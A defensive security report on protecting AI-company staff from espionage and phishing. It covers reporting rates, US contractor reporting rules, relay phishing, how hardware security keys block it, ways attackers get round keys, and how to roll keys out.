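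Some people are also much more likely to report than others. Of the university employees who had reported one simulated email, 42.6% reported the next, compared with 4.1% of everyone else. These are raw figures, so they don't show whether reporting becomes a habit or whether some people are more conscientious. At these rates, a team of nine with no recent reporters has a 31% chance of producing at least one report. If one of the nine is a recent reporter, the chance rises to 59%. A company could try to find or recruit one such person in every sensitive team.

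A company would need a reporting rate of about 23% to have a 90% chance of hearing about a campaign that targets nine people. The frequent computer users in Switzerland came close to that rate. Halving a 12.5% click rate would still leave a 44% chance that at least one of the nine people would click. So simulated phishing is probably better used to get more people to report than to get fewer to click.

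### What the law requires of people with clearances

US defence contractors have had to report suspicious contacts for years. Two sets of rules apply. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117) covers companies that handle classified information. The current text of its reporting section is in eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), issued by the Security Executive Agent (2017), covers individuals with access to classified information or in sensitive government positions. The Director of National Intelligence, who is the Security Executive Agent, signed the directive in December 2016, according to ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*.

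For contractors, the main duties are:

| Who must report | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with a clearance | Attempts to draw out, buy or extort classified information; unofficial contact with a suspected foreign intelligence service; close continuing relationships with foreign nationals | Beforehand if planned, otherwise as soon as possible | The company's facility security officer |
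| Company | Suspicious contacts with cleared employees; attempts to get unauthorised access to its cleared facility | No fixed deadline | The agency that supervises its security, usually DCSA for defence contractors |
| Company | Actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its locations | Promptly and in writing, though it may telephone first | The nearest FBI field office, with a copy to the supervising agency |

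Cleared employees don't have to report limited or casual public contact with foreigners, but they do have to report exchanges of personal information, which could cover many conversations at a conference. Jones's *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* quotes DCSA guidance that narrows this requirement. An exchange counts only if the employee knows the person's name and nationality, reveals something that isn't normally public, and has or expects repeated contact. Contact that is purely part of the job is exempt.

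An employee who fails to report can lose their clearance, and telling the wrong organisation doesn't help much. In a 2024 case that Jones describes, an appeal board held that a man's reports to the FBI and a former employer did not fulfil his duty to tell his new employer.

These rules apply to few people at AI companies. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) brought SEAD 3 into the contractor regulations and applies it to contractor staff who have been granted eligibility for classified information. The rules therefore cover an engineer who works on a classified government project. Priya has no clearance and her training method isn't classified, so neither set of rules requires her to report Tomas, however valuable the method is.

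If Priya's employer has classified contracts, its own duty to report to the FBI may be broader, because Part 117 covers possible espionage at any of the company's locations. Its lawyers should decide whether that includes attempts to steal unclassified methods. Part 117 doesn't apply to an AI company without classified contracts.

### What contractors' reports add up to

The contractor system covers more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 facilities, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*. HSToday reports nearly 24,000 suspicious contact reports in the 2021 fiscal year. In August 2025, DCSA's director put the previous year's figure at over 32,000, of which the agency considered 3,000 to 4,000 serious (Joyce (2025), in *DCSA Director*). Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* gives figures of 30,000 contacts a year and 4,000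 or 5,000 credible reports.

The increase since 2021 could mean that spies have become more active, that staff have become more willing to report, or both.

At the director's rate, an AI company with 2,000 employees would get about 64 contact reports a year, six to eight of them serious. This is only a rough guide, since AI researchers may attract more or less attention than defence workers and usually have no legal duty to report. But if a company that size gets only two reports a year, it should suspect that its staff aren't reporting every contact.

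Ordinary phishing evidently isn't in these totals. Joyce also reports that one large contractor deals with 65,000 phishing attempts a month, twice the number of contact reports the whole industry files in a year. An AI company should likewise count reported emails and reported approaches separately, or the volume of emails will obscure the approaches.

Thousands of reports from many companies can also show which methods are common, which no single company could work out from its own reports. DCSA (2026) found that 28% of reported attempts to collect information involved sending a CV to a contractor. Another 21% exploited experts, for example through paid consultations, and 16% exploited business dealings such as partnerships. A company that knew only about phishing would not have known to train the staff who handle CVs, consultations and partnerships.

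AI companies have no comparable public system. The US government did take several steps in 2026 to work with them more closely:

- In June, a presidential memo told agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and guard their most advanced models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).
- In September, six AI companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).
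- In December, the National Security Agency announced that it was working with AI laboratories against foreign services that target "their models, research, and people" (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

The memo instructs agencies and the accord is voluntary, so neither gives AI companies a duty like the one contractors have. The NSA's statement doesn't explain how a company would pass on a report.

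In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the administration had disbanded a Justice and Commerce department strike force that targeted technology theft.

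An AI company should therefore arrange a named contact at the nearest FBI field office and an agreement with other laboratories to exchange warnings about methods and false identities. The largest companies already have well-connected advisers. Constantin notes that a former head of the NSA sits on OpenAI's board and that a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic. But an analyst who hears about Tomas at six in the evening needs a phone number to call, and the company should give it to her in advance.

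### Why people say nothing

Employees may not report a suspicious message because they doubt that it matters or don't want to fill in a long form. Those who have typed a password into a fake page may be embarrassed or afraid of losing their job. An employee on a work visa has more to lose, because dismissal could mean leaving the country, and may also worry that the company will give their name to the authorities.

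There is much less research on what motivates people to report phishing than on clicking. Lain and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people were reluctant to report phishing because they couldn't see what happened to their reports or because the response was slow. A company can fix both problems fairly cheaply.

The Swiss trial suggests that a simple reporting button and positive feedback both help. Every participant had the button, so the trial can't show how much difference it made. Employees who heard that they had correctly spotted a suspicious email went on to report more than those who heard only about their false alarms.

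Telling people that they reported an email correctly probably helps less than it seems to. Only people with at least one correct report could get this feedback, while the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless emails. Frequent reporters are more likely to be right at least once, so they tended to end up in the first group anyway. A thank-you message may still be worth sending, since it takes almost no effort.

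Lessons shown after a click seem to help less. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised a person's chance of reporting the next email by only about 0.8 percentage points.

Fear is harder to deal with because employees have to believe the company's promises. A promise not to punish honest mistakes should be in writing, and managers should know that breaking it is misconduct. Companies with classified contracts must have a graduated scale of discipline for staff who mishandle classified information, so they have to explain where the promise stops. An executive who tells staff about a fake message that fooled her would probably make the promise more believable, though nobody seems to have tested this.

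The company should explain beforehand to employees on visas when it would contact the FBI, who makes that decision, and whether it would give the FBI their name. It shouldn't promise total secrecy, because a court or the law may require disclosure. It can offer to pay for an independent immigration lawyer.

Staff should first report suspicious contacts to someone outside the team that monitors employees for internal risks. If that team takes the reports, reporting a mistake feels like inviting an investigation into oneself. The person who takes the report should pass on only what the investigators need.

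### A short reporting rule

The rule should fit on one screen. It might read:

> **Tell security the same day** if anyone, of any nationality, keeps asking about a closed topic after you have declined, offers you a job linked to a foreign government or money for information, asks you to hide a request from the company, threatens you, or sends a file, link or login request that you can't confirm. Tell us too if you said, opened or typed something you now regret. **If you typed a password or ran a file, phone us at once.** Otherwise, press the report button or call the security number from any phone. For anything personal, call the private contact instead. You don't need proof, and you shouldn't investigate. You needn't report friendships, family or ordinary technical conversations, unless you hold a clearance that requires it. We won't penalise you for an honest mistake or a false alarm, and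 we will tell you what we found if we can.

The person who takes the call can ask the remaining questions. SEAD 3 has a useful list for attempted elicitation: when it happened, who was involved, what they did, how they made contact, their electronic address, what information they wanted, and the current status. The list doesn't include the contact's citizenship.

### False alarms and foreign friends

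Many reports will be false alarms. During the Swiss trial, staff reported 7,191 emails that weren't simulations. About half were harmless and another third were spam or unwanted newsletters. An automatic filter sorted most of them, leaving 689 for people to classify, about 1.5 a day. At that rate, an AI company with 2,000 employees would have to examine roughly one email a week by hand. The filter may have made mistakes that nobody noticed, since people reviewed only a small share of its decisions.

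A mistaken report wastes little work, so the company has no reason to scold an engineer who reports a genuine invitation. It should thank him and confirm that the invitation is real so he can accept it.

A false alarm about a person can do far more harm. An innocent professor may lose a collaboration, or a colleague may lose access to the project they have worked on for years. Contractors must not report adverse information about their own employees on the basis of "rumor or innuendo", and AI companies should adopt the same standard. Someone who reports a colleague should describe what they saw or heard. Unless the danger is urgent, the company should check the account and hear the colleague's side before restricting anything.

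Other parts of the government's rules would be a bad model. SEAD 3 requires cleared staff to report colleagues' alcohol abuse, unexplained wealth, and apparent mental health problems that might affect the protection of secrets. In an ordinary company, a rule like that would mostly lead people to hide their illnesses from each other.

Statistics about nationality can also mislead staff. DCSA traced 43% of the incidents in its 2026 report to entities from East Asia and the Pacific. That doesn't mean a Korean researcher who asks an employee a question is likely to be a spy, because nearly all such researchers are honest. The figure also depends on which contacts employees choose to report. If they find Chinese strangers more suspicious than Canadian ones who ask the same questions, the share will rise without any change in espionage. Once a year, someone should read the company's contact reports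 and ask whether the employee would have reported an American who behaved the same way.

The company should also limit how long it keeps names. But Tomas worked on Priya for months, so deleting every unproven report after 30 days would make it hard to connect his approaches. It seems a reasonable compromise to keep the names for a year or two, and after that only a description of the method.

Cleared staff will sometimes have to report colleagues who have done nothing wrong. SEAD 3 counts anyone who isn't a US citizen or national as a foreign national, including people with green cards. If a cleared engineer becomes close friends with a green card holder at the next desk, he has to report the friendship, though not that they work together. The company should explain this to everyone, so that the friend doesn't take the report as an accusation. It should not extend the duty to staff without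 clearances, because many of them would have to report most of the people they know.

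## Protecting accounts when someone is deceived

In the hypothetical attack on nine engineers, the security team took 38 minutes to phone the one who had typed his password. That is quick, but an attacker can use a password within seconds, so the company also needs a login method that protects the account before anyone notices the attack.

One-time codes don't fully protect accounts when someone is deceived, though many companies that use them think they do. Staff enter a code from their phone as well as a password, which is a form of multi-factor authentication (requiring two different kinds of proof of identity). This stops an attacker who has only the password, but not one who runs a fake site that relays both the password and the code to the real site in real time.

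### How a fake site relays a password and a code

Suppose Tomas's link takes Priya to a perfect copy of her company's login page, on a server he controls:

1. Priya types her username and password into the fake page.
2. Tomas's server immediately enters them on the real login page.
3. The real site accepts them and asks for the six-digit code from her phone.
4. The fake page asks Priya for the code.
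5. She types it in.
6. Tomas's server enters it on the real site before it expires.
7. The real site sends the server a session token, a piece of data that proves a browser has already logged in.
8. The fake page forwards Priya to a harmless document, so she suspects nothing.

Codes commonly change every 30 seconds, but a computer can pass one on in about a second. Sites should also accept each code only once, but this doesn't protect Priya, because Tomas's server uses her code first.

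Security firms usually call relay phishing an "adversary-in-the-middle" attack. Attackers can use ready-made tools. Bordjiba's *Uncloaking VoidProxy* describes a service that targets Microsoft and Google accounts and captures passwords, codes and session tokens as victims log in.

### Why a security key defeats the relay

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or communicates with a phone held next to it. It stores private keys, which are secret numbers used to sign messages. Each private key has a matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to create one. A passkey is a login that uses a pair of these keys, and its private key can be stored on a phone, a computer or a security key.

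Priya registers her security key on the company's real login page. The device creates a new pair of keys for that page's web address, keeps the private key, and sends the public key to the site. After that, a login works like this:

| Step | On the real site | On Tomas's fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The site sends a new random number | Tomas's server gets a challenge from the real site and passes it on |
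| Address | The browser gives the device the real site's address | The browser gives the device the fake site's address |
| Signature | Priya touches the device, which signs the challenge and the address | The device has no private key for this address, so it signs nothing |
| Check | The site uses her public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and address are its own | The real site receives no signature and refuses the login |

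Even if a faulty device signed the fake address, the real site would reject the signature. Tomas couldn't correct the address, because any change would make the signature invalid. He also couldn't save a signature for later, because each login has a new challenge. The US standards institute, NIST, requires challenges of at least 64 bits, which allows at least 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different values.

Priya doesn't have to notice the odd address, because her browser and device check it. Phishing-resistant authentication is any login method whose proof of identity works only on the genuine site, which excludes all codes that people type in. NIST specifies that it must work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in.

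The protection depends on the web address being genuine. An attacker who took control of the company's address could still receive valid signatures, but this is much harder than sending Priya a link.

### What happened at companies that used keys

Google began requiring all its staff to use security keys in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since the requirement began.

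In July 2022, attackers targeted Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. According to the company's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, all linking to a fake login page. The attackers had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, so automatic checks missed it. The page relayed passwords to the attackers and could also relay login codes.

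Attackers tricked three Cloudflare employees into entering their passwords, but could not log in with those passwords because Cloudflare required a security key for every application. Twilio, a communications company, disclosed that a very similar attack on it had succeeded at around the same time.

Three out of 76 is about 4%, close to the 3% who gave a password in the university's simulated phishing campaigns. If 3% of people give up their passwords, an attacker who targets 76 people has about a 90% chance of getting at least one, so training would have had to be nearly perfect to keep the attacker from getting any.

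Neither company ran a controlled trial, and companies that buy security keys for all their staff are probably careful in other ways too. Cloudflare also sells security products. But its records show that attackers entered correct passwords and failed at the next step, which is direct evidence of what stopped them.

In research Google published in 2019, codes sent by text message blocked 76% of targeted attacks on ordinary users' accounts, while security keys blocked all of them. Cloudflare's *The (hard) key to stop phishing* (2022) cites this research in recommending that companies replace such codes.

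### How common these logins are now

*The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (Liu, 2025) covers logins by employees of companies that use Okta's login software. In January 2025, 14.0% of these employees used a phishing-resistant method, up from 8.6% a year earlier. About 93% still used a password for at least some logins.

The FIDO Alliance survey *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the industry group behind the main standard, reports a much higher figure, with 68% of organisations with at least 500 employees deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff. Both figures can be right, because the survey came 15 months later and counts a company even if only ten employees are in a pilot, whereas Okta counted people who had used the method.

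Microsoft has gone further than most companies. By November 2025, it had enforced phishing-resistant logins for 99.6% of its employees and devices, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). The same rate at an AI company with 2,000 employees would leave eight people unprotected. Even a gap that small could matter, because the SugarGh0st emails seemed to target fewer than ten people.

Attackers still do well against everyone else:

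- In January 2026, callers posing as IT staff told employees that their company was updating its login settings. They sent them to fake pages, collected their passwords and codes, and then registered their own devices on the accounts (Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks*). Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) describes a significant escalation in such attacks.
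- In March, police disrupted 330 web domains used by Tycoon 2FA, a popular relay kit. Some of its customers carried on regardless, according to Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks*.
- In April, emails supposedly from Anthropic reached more than 2,000 organisations in three days. They told people that their Claude accounts had broken the rules and invited them to appeal. The last page had gone offline before Microsoft could examine it, but the evidence pointed to a relay of Microsoft logins.

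The January callers could also defeat phone prompts that ask an employee to choose the number shown on the login screen, because they could tell the employee which number to choose.

### The official guidance, and what AI companies disclose

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out three levels of login:

| Level | Proof of identity | Phishing resistance | Longest session |
|---|---|---|---|
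| 1 | One kind, such as a password | Optional | 30 days (recommended) |
| 2 | Two kinds | Sites must offer it, and US federal agencies must require it of staff, contractors and partners | 24 hours, or 1 hour without activity (both recommended) |
| 3 | Two kinds, including a private key that nobody can copy off its device | Required | 12 hours (required), or 15 minutes without activity (recommended) |

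An AI company could sensibly use level 3 for anyone who can access model weights or training code, or reset other people's accounts. Everyone else could use level 2, with phishing resistance required. A 15-minute limit on email would frustrate engineers, so the company should apply it only to the sensitive systems.

Level 3 rules out synced passkeys, which a cloud account copies between a person's devices. Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* reports that businesses mostly choose passkeys bound to one piece of hardware, which are safer.

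In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it uses hardware keys for staff logins. An employee who needs access to model weights must also give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. In a press release from Yubico, which makes the YubiKey hardware key, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called YubiKeys "a standard part of how we protect OpenAI employees".

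Neither statement gives the number of remaining exceptions, but Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work. That disclosure is useful because an attacker needs only one exception.

OpenAI has published more about protecting its customers. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. The setting also disables recovery by email or text message, and OpenAI's support staff can't restore a locked account. Since September 2026, security researchers who want individual access to OpenAI's most capable models for cyber work have had to use this setting with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A company can't be quite this strict with its own staff, because someone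 has to be able to restore access for employees who are locked out, but removing the weaker login and recovery methods is the right idea.

### Five ways round a security key

**A weaker login still works.** Tomas's fake page can leave out the security key option and offer only "use a code instead". Hogan Lovells' *Adversary-in-the-middle attacks can subvert passkey protections* describes this trick. If Priya's account still accepts codes, the relay works as before. Turning off every weaker method prevents this. If everyone who gives away a password also gives away a code, the attacker's 24% chance of success against nine employees, calculated earlier, falls to 6% when only two of them can still use codes, and to zero by this route when none can.

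**The help desk resets the login.** In July 2025 Clorox, the American bleach maker, sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for $380 million in damages. Clorox alleged that in August 2023 a hacker phoned the help desk and obtained new passwords and login resets without anyone checking the caller's identity. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its security.

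The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends stricter identity checks, approval and close monitoring for resets and new device registrations. The directory call and manager's agreement described earlier would meet the first two. The help desk's software should also prevent agents from resetting a sensitive account alone, since a tired agent may give in to a convincing caller, especially one with a cloned voice.

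The January 2026 attackers reversed the roles and posed as the help desk. To counter this, the company can require anyone registering a new device to use a security key they already have, and tell staff that the help desk will never phone to ask them to log in.

**The employee approves the attacker's device or app.** Some devices, such as meeting-room screens, have no convenient way to log in, so they display a short code that the user enters on the real login page from another computer. An attacker can start this process on his own machine and send Sam the code, perhaps as the "access code" for a meeting. Sam checks that the page's address is genuine, enters the code, and uses his security key, which logs the attacker's machine in as Sam.

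A malicious app works similarly. It uses a genuine approval page to ask for permission to read Sam's email, and may keep that permission after he changes his password. The company should turn off device codes except for the few machines that need them, and let staff connect only apps the security team has approved. It also has to monitor the approved apps. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions that hackers used a compromised third-party AI account to reach internal systems at Vercel, a web-hosting company.

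**Malware steals a logged-in session.** An attacker who copies Priya's session token doesn't need to log in. AI staff may be especially easy to reach this way because they like trying new models. On 24 April 2026, within hours of DeepSeek previewing its V4 model, someone posted a fake installer on GitHub with malware that steals login data. Four days later, Microsoft found the installer's page at the top of Bing's results for the model's weights. Sultan (2026) reports in *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms* that fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads also steal browser sessions.

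The best countermeasure is to allow only approved software to run on work computers, a restriction Anthropic says it has introduced on its devices. Shorter sessions also help. If malware copies a token at a random moment, the attacker can use it for 15 days on average when sessions last 30 days, but only six hours when they last 12 hours. Shorter sessions help little if the malware stays on the computer, because it can copy the next token too. Some systems can tie a session to one device, so that a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. After an infection, the security team must end every session, since changing the password may leave old sessions open.

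In 2022, attackers got into a Cisco employee's personal Google account, where the employee's browser had saved a work password. They then phoned the employee and sent repeated login requests until the employee approved one. A passkey synced to a personal cloud account could create a similar risk. The company should stop work browsers from copying anything to personal accounts, and use hardware keys for sensitive roles. It could also give staff a hardware key for their personal email, because attackers write to them there too.

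### Rolling out the keys

A company that gives keys to everyone on the same Monday will swamp its help desk, and a swamped help desk grants exceptions. It is safer to go in stages:

| Stage | Who gets keys | When to start the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who run the login system and the help desk | They can restore a locked account without any old method |
| 2 | People who can reach model weights, training code or security systems | Every program they need accepts a key |
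| 3 | Executives and their assistants, finance staff, recruiters | They have used both keys, including on a trip |
| 4 | All other employees and contractors | Login records show no other method for a month |

Administrators come before researchers because anyone who takes over an administrator's account may be able to reset everyone else's.

Each person should get two security keys in person and register both on the spot. One can stay with the laptop, and the other should stay at home or in a locked drawer. If each key has a 5% chance of going missing during a year, 100 people in a company of 2,000 would lock themselves out with one key each. With two keys each, about five would (2,000 × 0.05²), and fewer if people replace a lost key promptly.

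A thief who finds Priya's key also needs her PIN. NIST allows at most ten wrong guesses in a row, so the thief has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing a random six-digit PIN.

After a group has used keys for two to four weeks, the company should turn off the old methods for that group: codes, text messages, phone approvals and recovery by email. A password can stay as an extra step alongside the key. An attacker can also use any codes kept as a backup, so the company should turn them off even though some managers will want to keep them.

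The company then needs a recovery procedure for people who lose both keys. They could come to an office, where someone who knows them checks their identity and their manager confirms the request. They get new keys that day but regain access to the most sensitive systems a day later, and the system alerts them to the change through every contact method on file. Twice a year, a volunteer should lock both keys in a safe and go through the procedure to check that it is fast enough, because help desk staff will soon invent a shortcut if it takes three days.

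The company also needs a couple of emergency accounts in case the login system fails. Each should have its own hardware key in a separate safe, and any use should set off an alarm.

### Checking that no fallback survives

The settings page may show that everyone must use a key while an old rule still exempts one application. Testers therefore have to try to get in:

- List every login method registered on every account, and investigate anything that isn't a hardware key or an approved passkey.
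- Create a test account in each group and try to log in without a key through the website, phone app, email program and remote-access system. Follow every "try another way" and "forgotten password" link.
- Run a harmless relay page against a test account, hide the key option, and see what the real site offers instead.
- Search the past month's successful logins for any other method.
- Phone the help desk and ask for a reset, using the volunteer exercise described earlier.
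- List the passwords and tokens that programs use to log in by themselves. No human touches a key for these, so each one needs an owner, narrow permissions and an expiry date.

The searches can run automatically every week. The rest should happen every few months and whenever the company adds a login system or takes over another firm. Any exception should have a named owner and an end date so that it doesn't become permanent.

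### What no login method can stop

A security key helps protect Priya's account, but it can't stop her from logging in correctly and later telling Tomas over dinner how many chips her team used. It also can't stop Sam from emailing a design document to someone he believes is a colleague, because he is authorized to open the file.

An employee recruited by a foreign service also logs in with a real key. NIST states that its login levels don't protect against people who deliberately share their credentials, and that few technical controls can detect this. Anthropic likewise excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its May 2025 measures were meant to stop.

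Other controls can limit the damage. Requiring a second person's approval makes it harder for one recruited employee to copy model weights, and capping outgoing data slows the copying. With a cap of one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days. But an employee could send a two-page description of a training method in a fraction of a second, or memorize it. To protect secrets that small, the company depends on few people knowing them and on those people not disclosing them.

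### Training or authentication

Some security managers would move most of the training budget to security keys. Phishing training lowers click rates by a few percentage points at best, while a security key protects an employee who clicks the link, believes the page is real and types in all the requested information.

Keys also compare well with training on cost. Suppose a key costs $60 and an hour of an employee's time costs the company $120. Giving 2,000 people two keys each would cost $240,000, the same as putting them all through a one-hour course. The course costs that again every year, whereas the keys should last for several. These prices are assumptions, and they leave out the engineers' work on old systems that don't accept keys, which could easily cost more than the keys.

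The argument for keeping both is that keys protect only the login. At Cloudflare, employees began reporting the text messages within about a minute, and the security team warned everyone eight minutes later. The hosting provider took the fake page down 37 minutes after the attack began. Without keys, this response would probably have come too late for the three employees who had typed their passwords, but the reports helped protect their colleagues. The page also included a download of remote-control software, which a security key wouldn't have blocked. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees, and it encourages staff to report anything odd even though more than 90% of reports are harmless.

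An AI company with a limited budget should pay for security keys, the removal of old login methods and a tested recovery procedure before another general course on suspicious links. It should keep the short reminders and the report button, which cost little. The hours saved by skipping the course are better spent on the help desk's call-backs, engineers' coding tests and rehearsals before conferences, because security keys give little or no protection in those situations.
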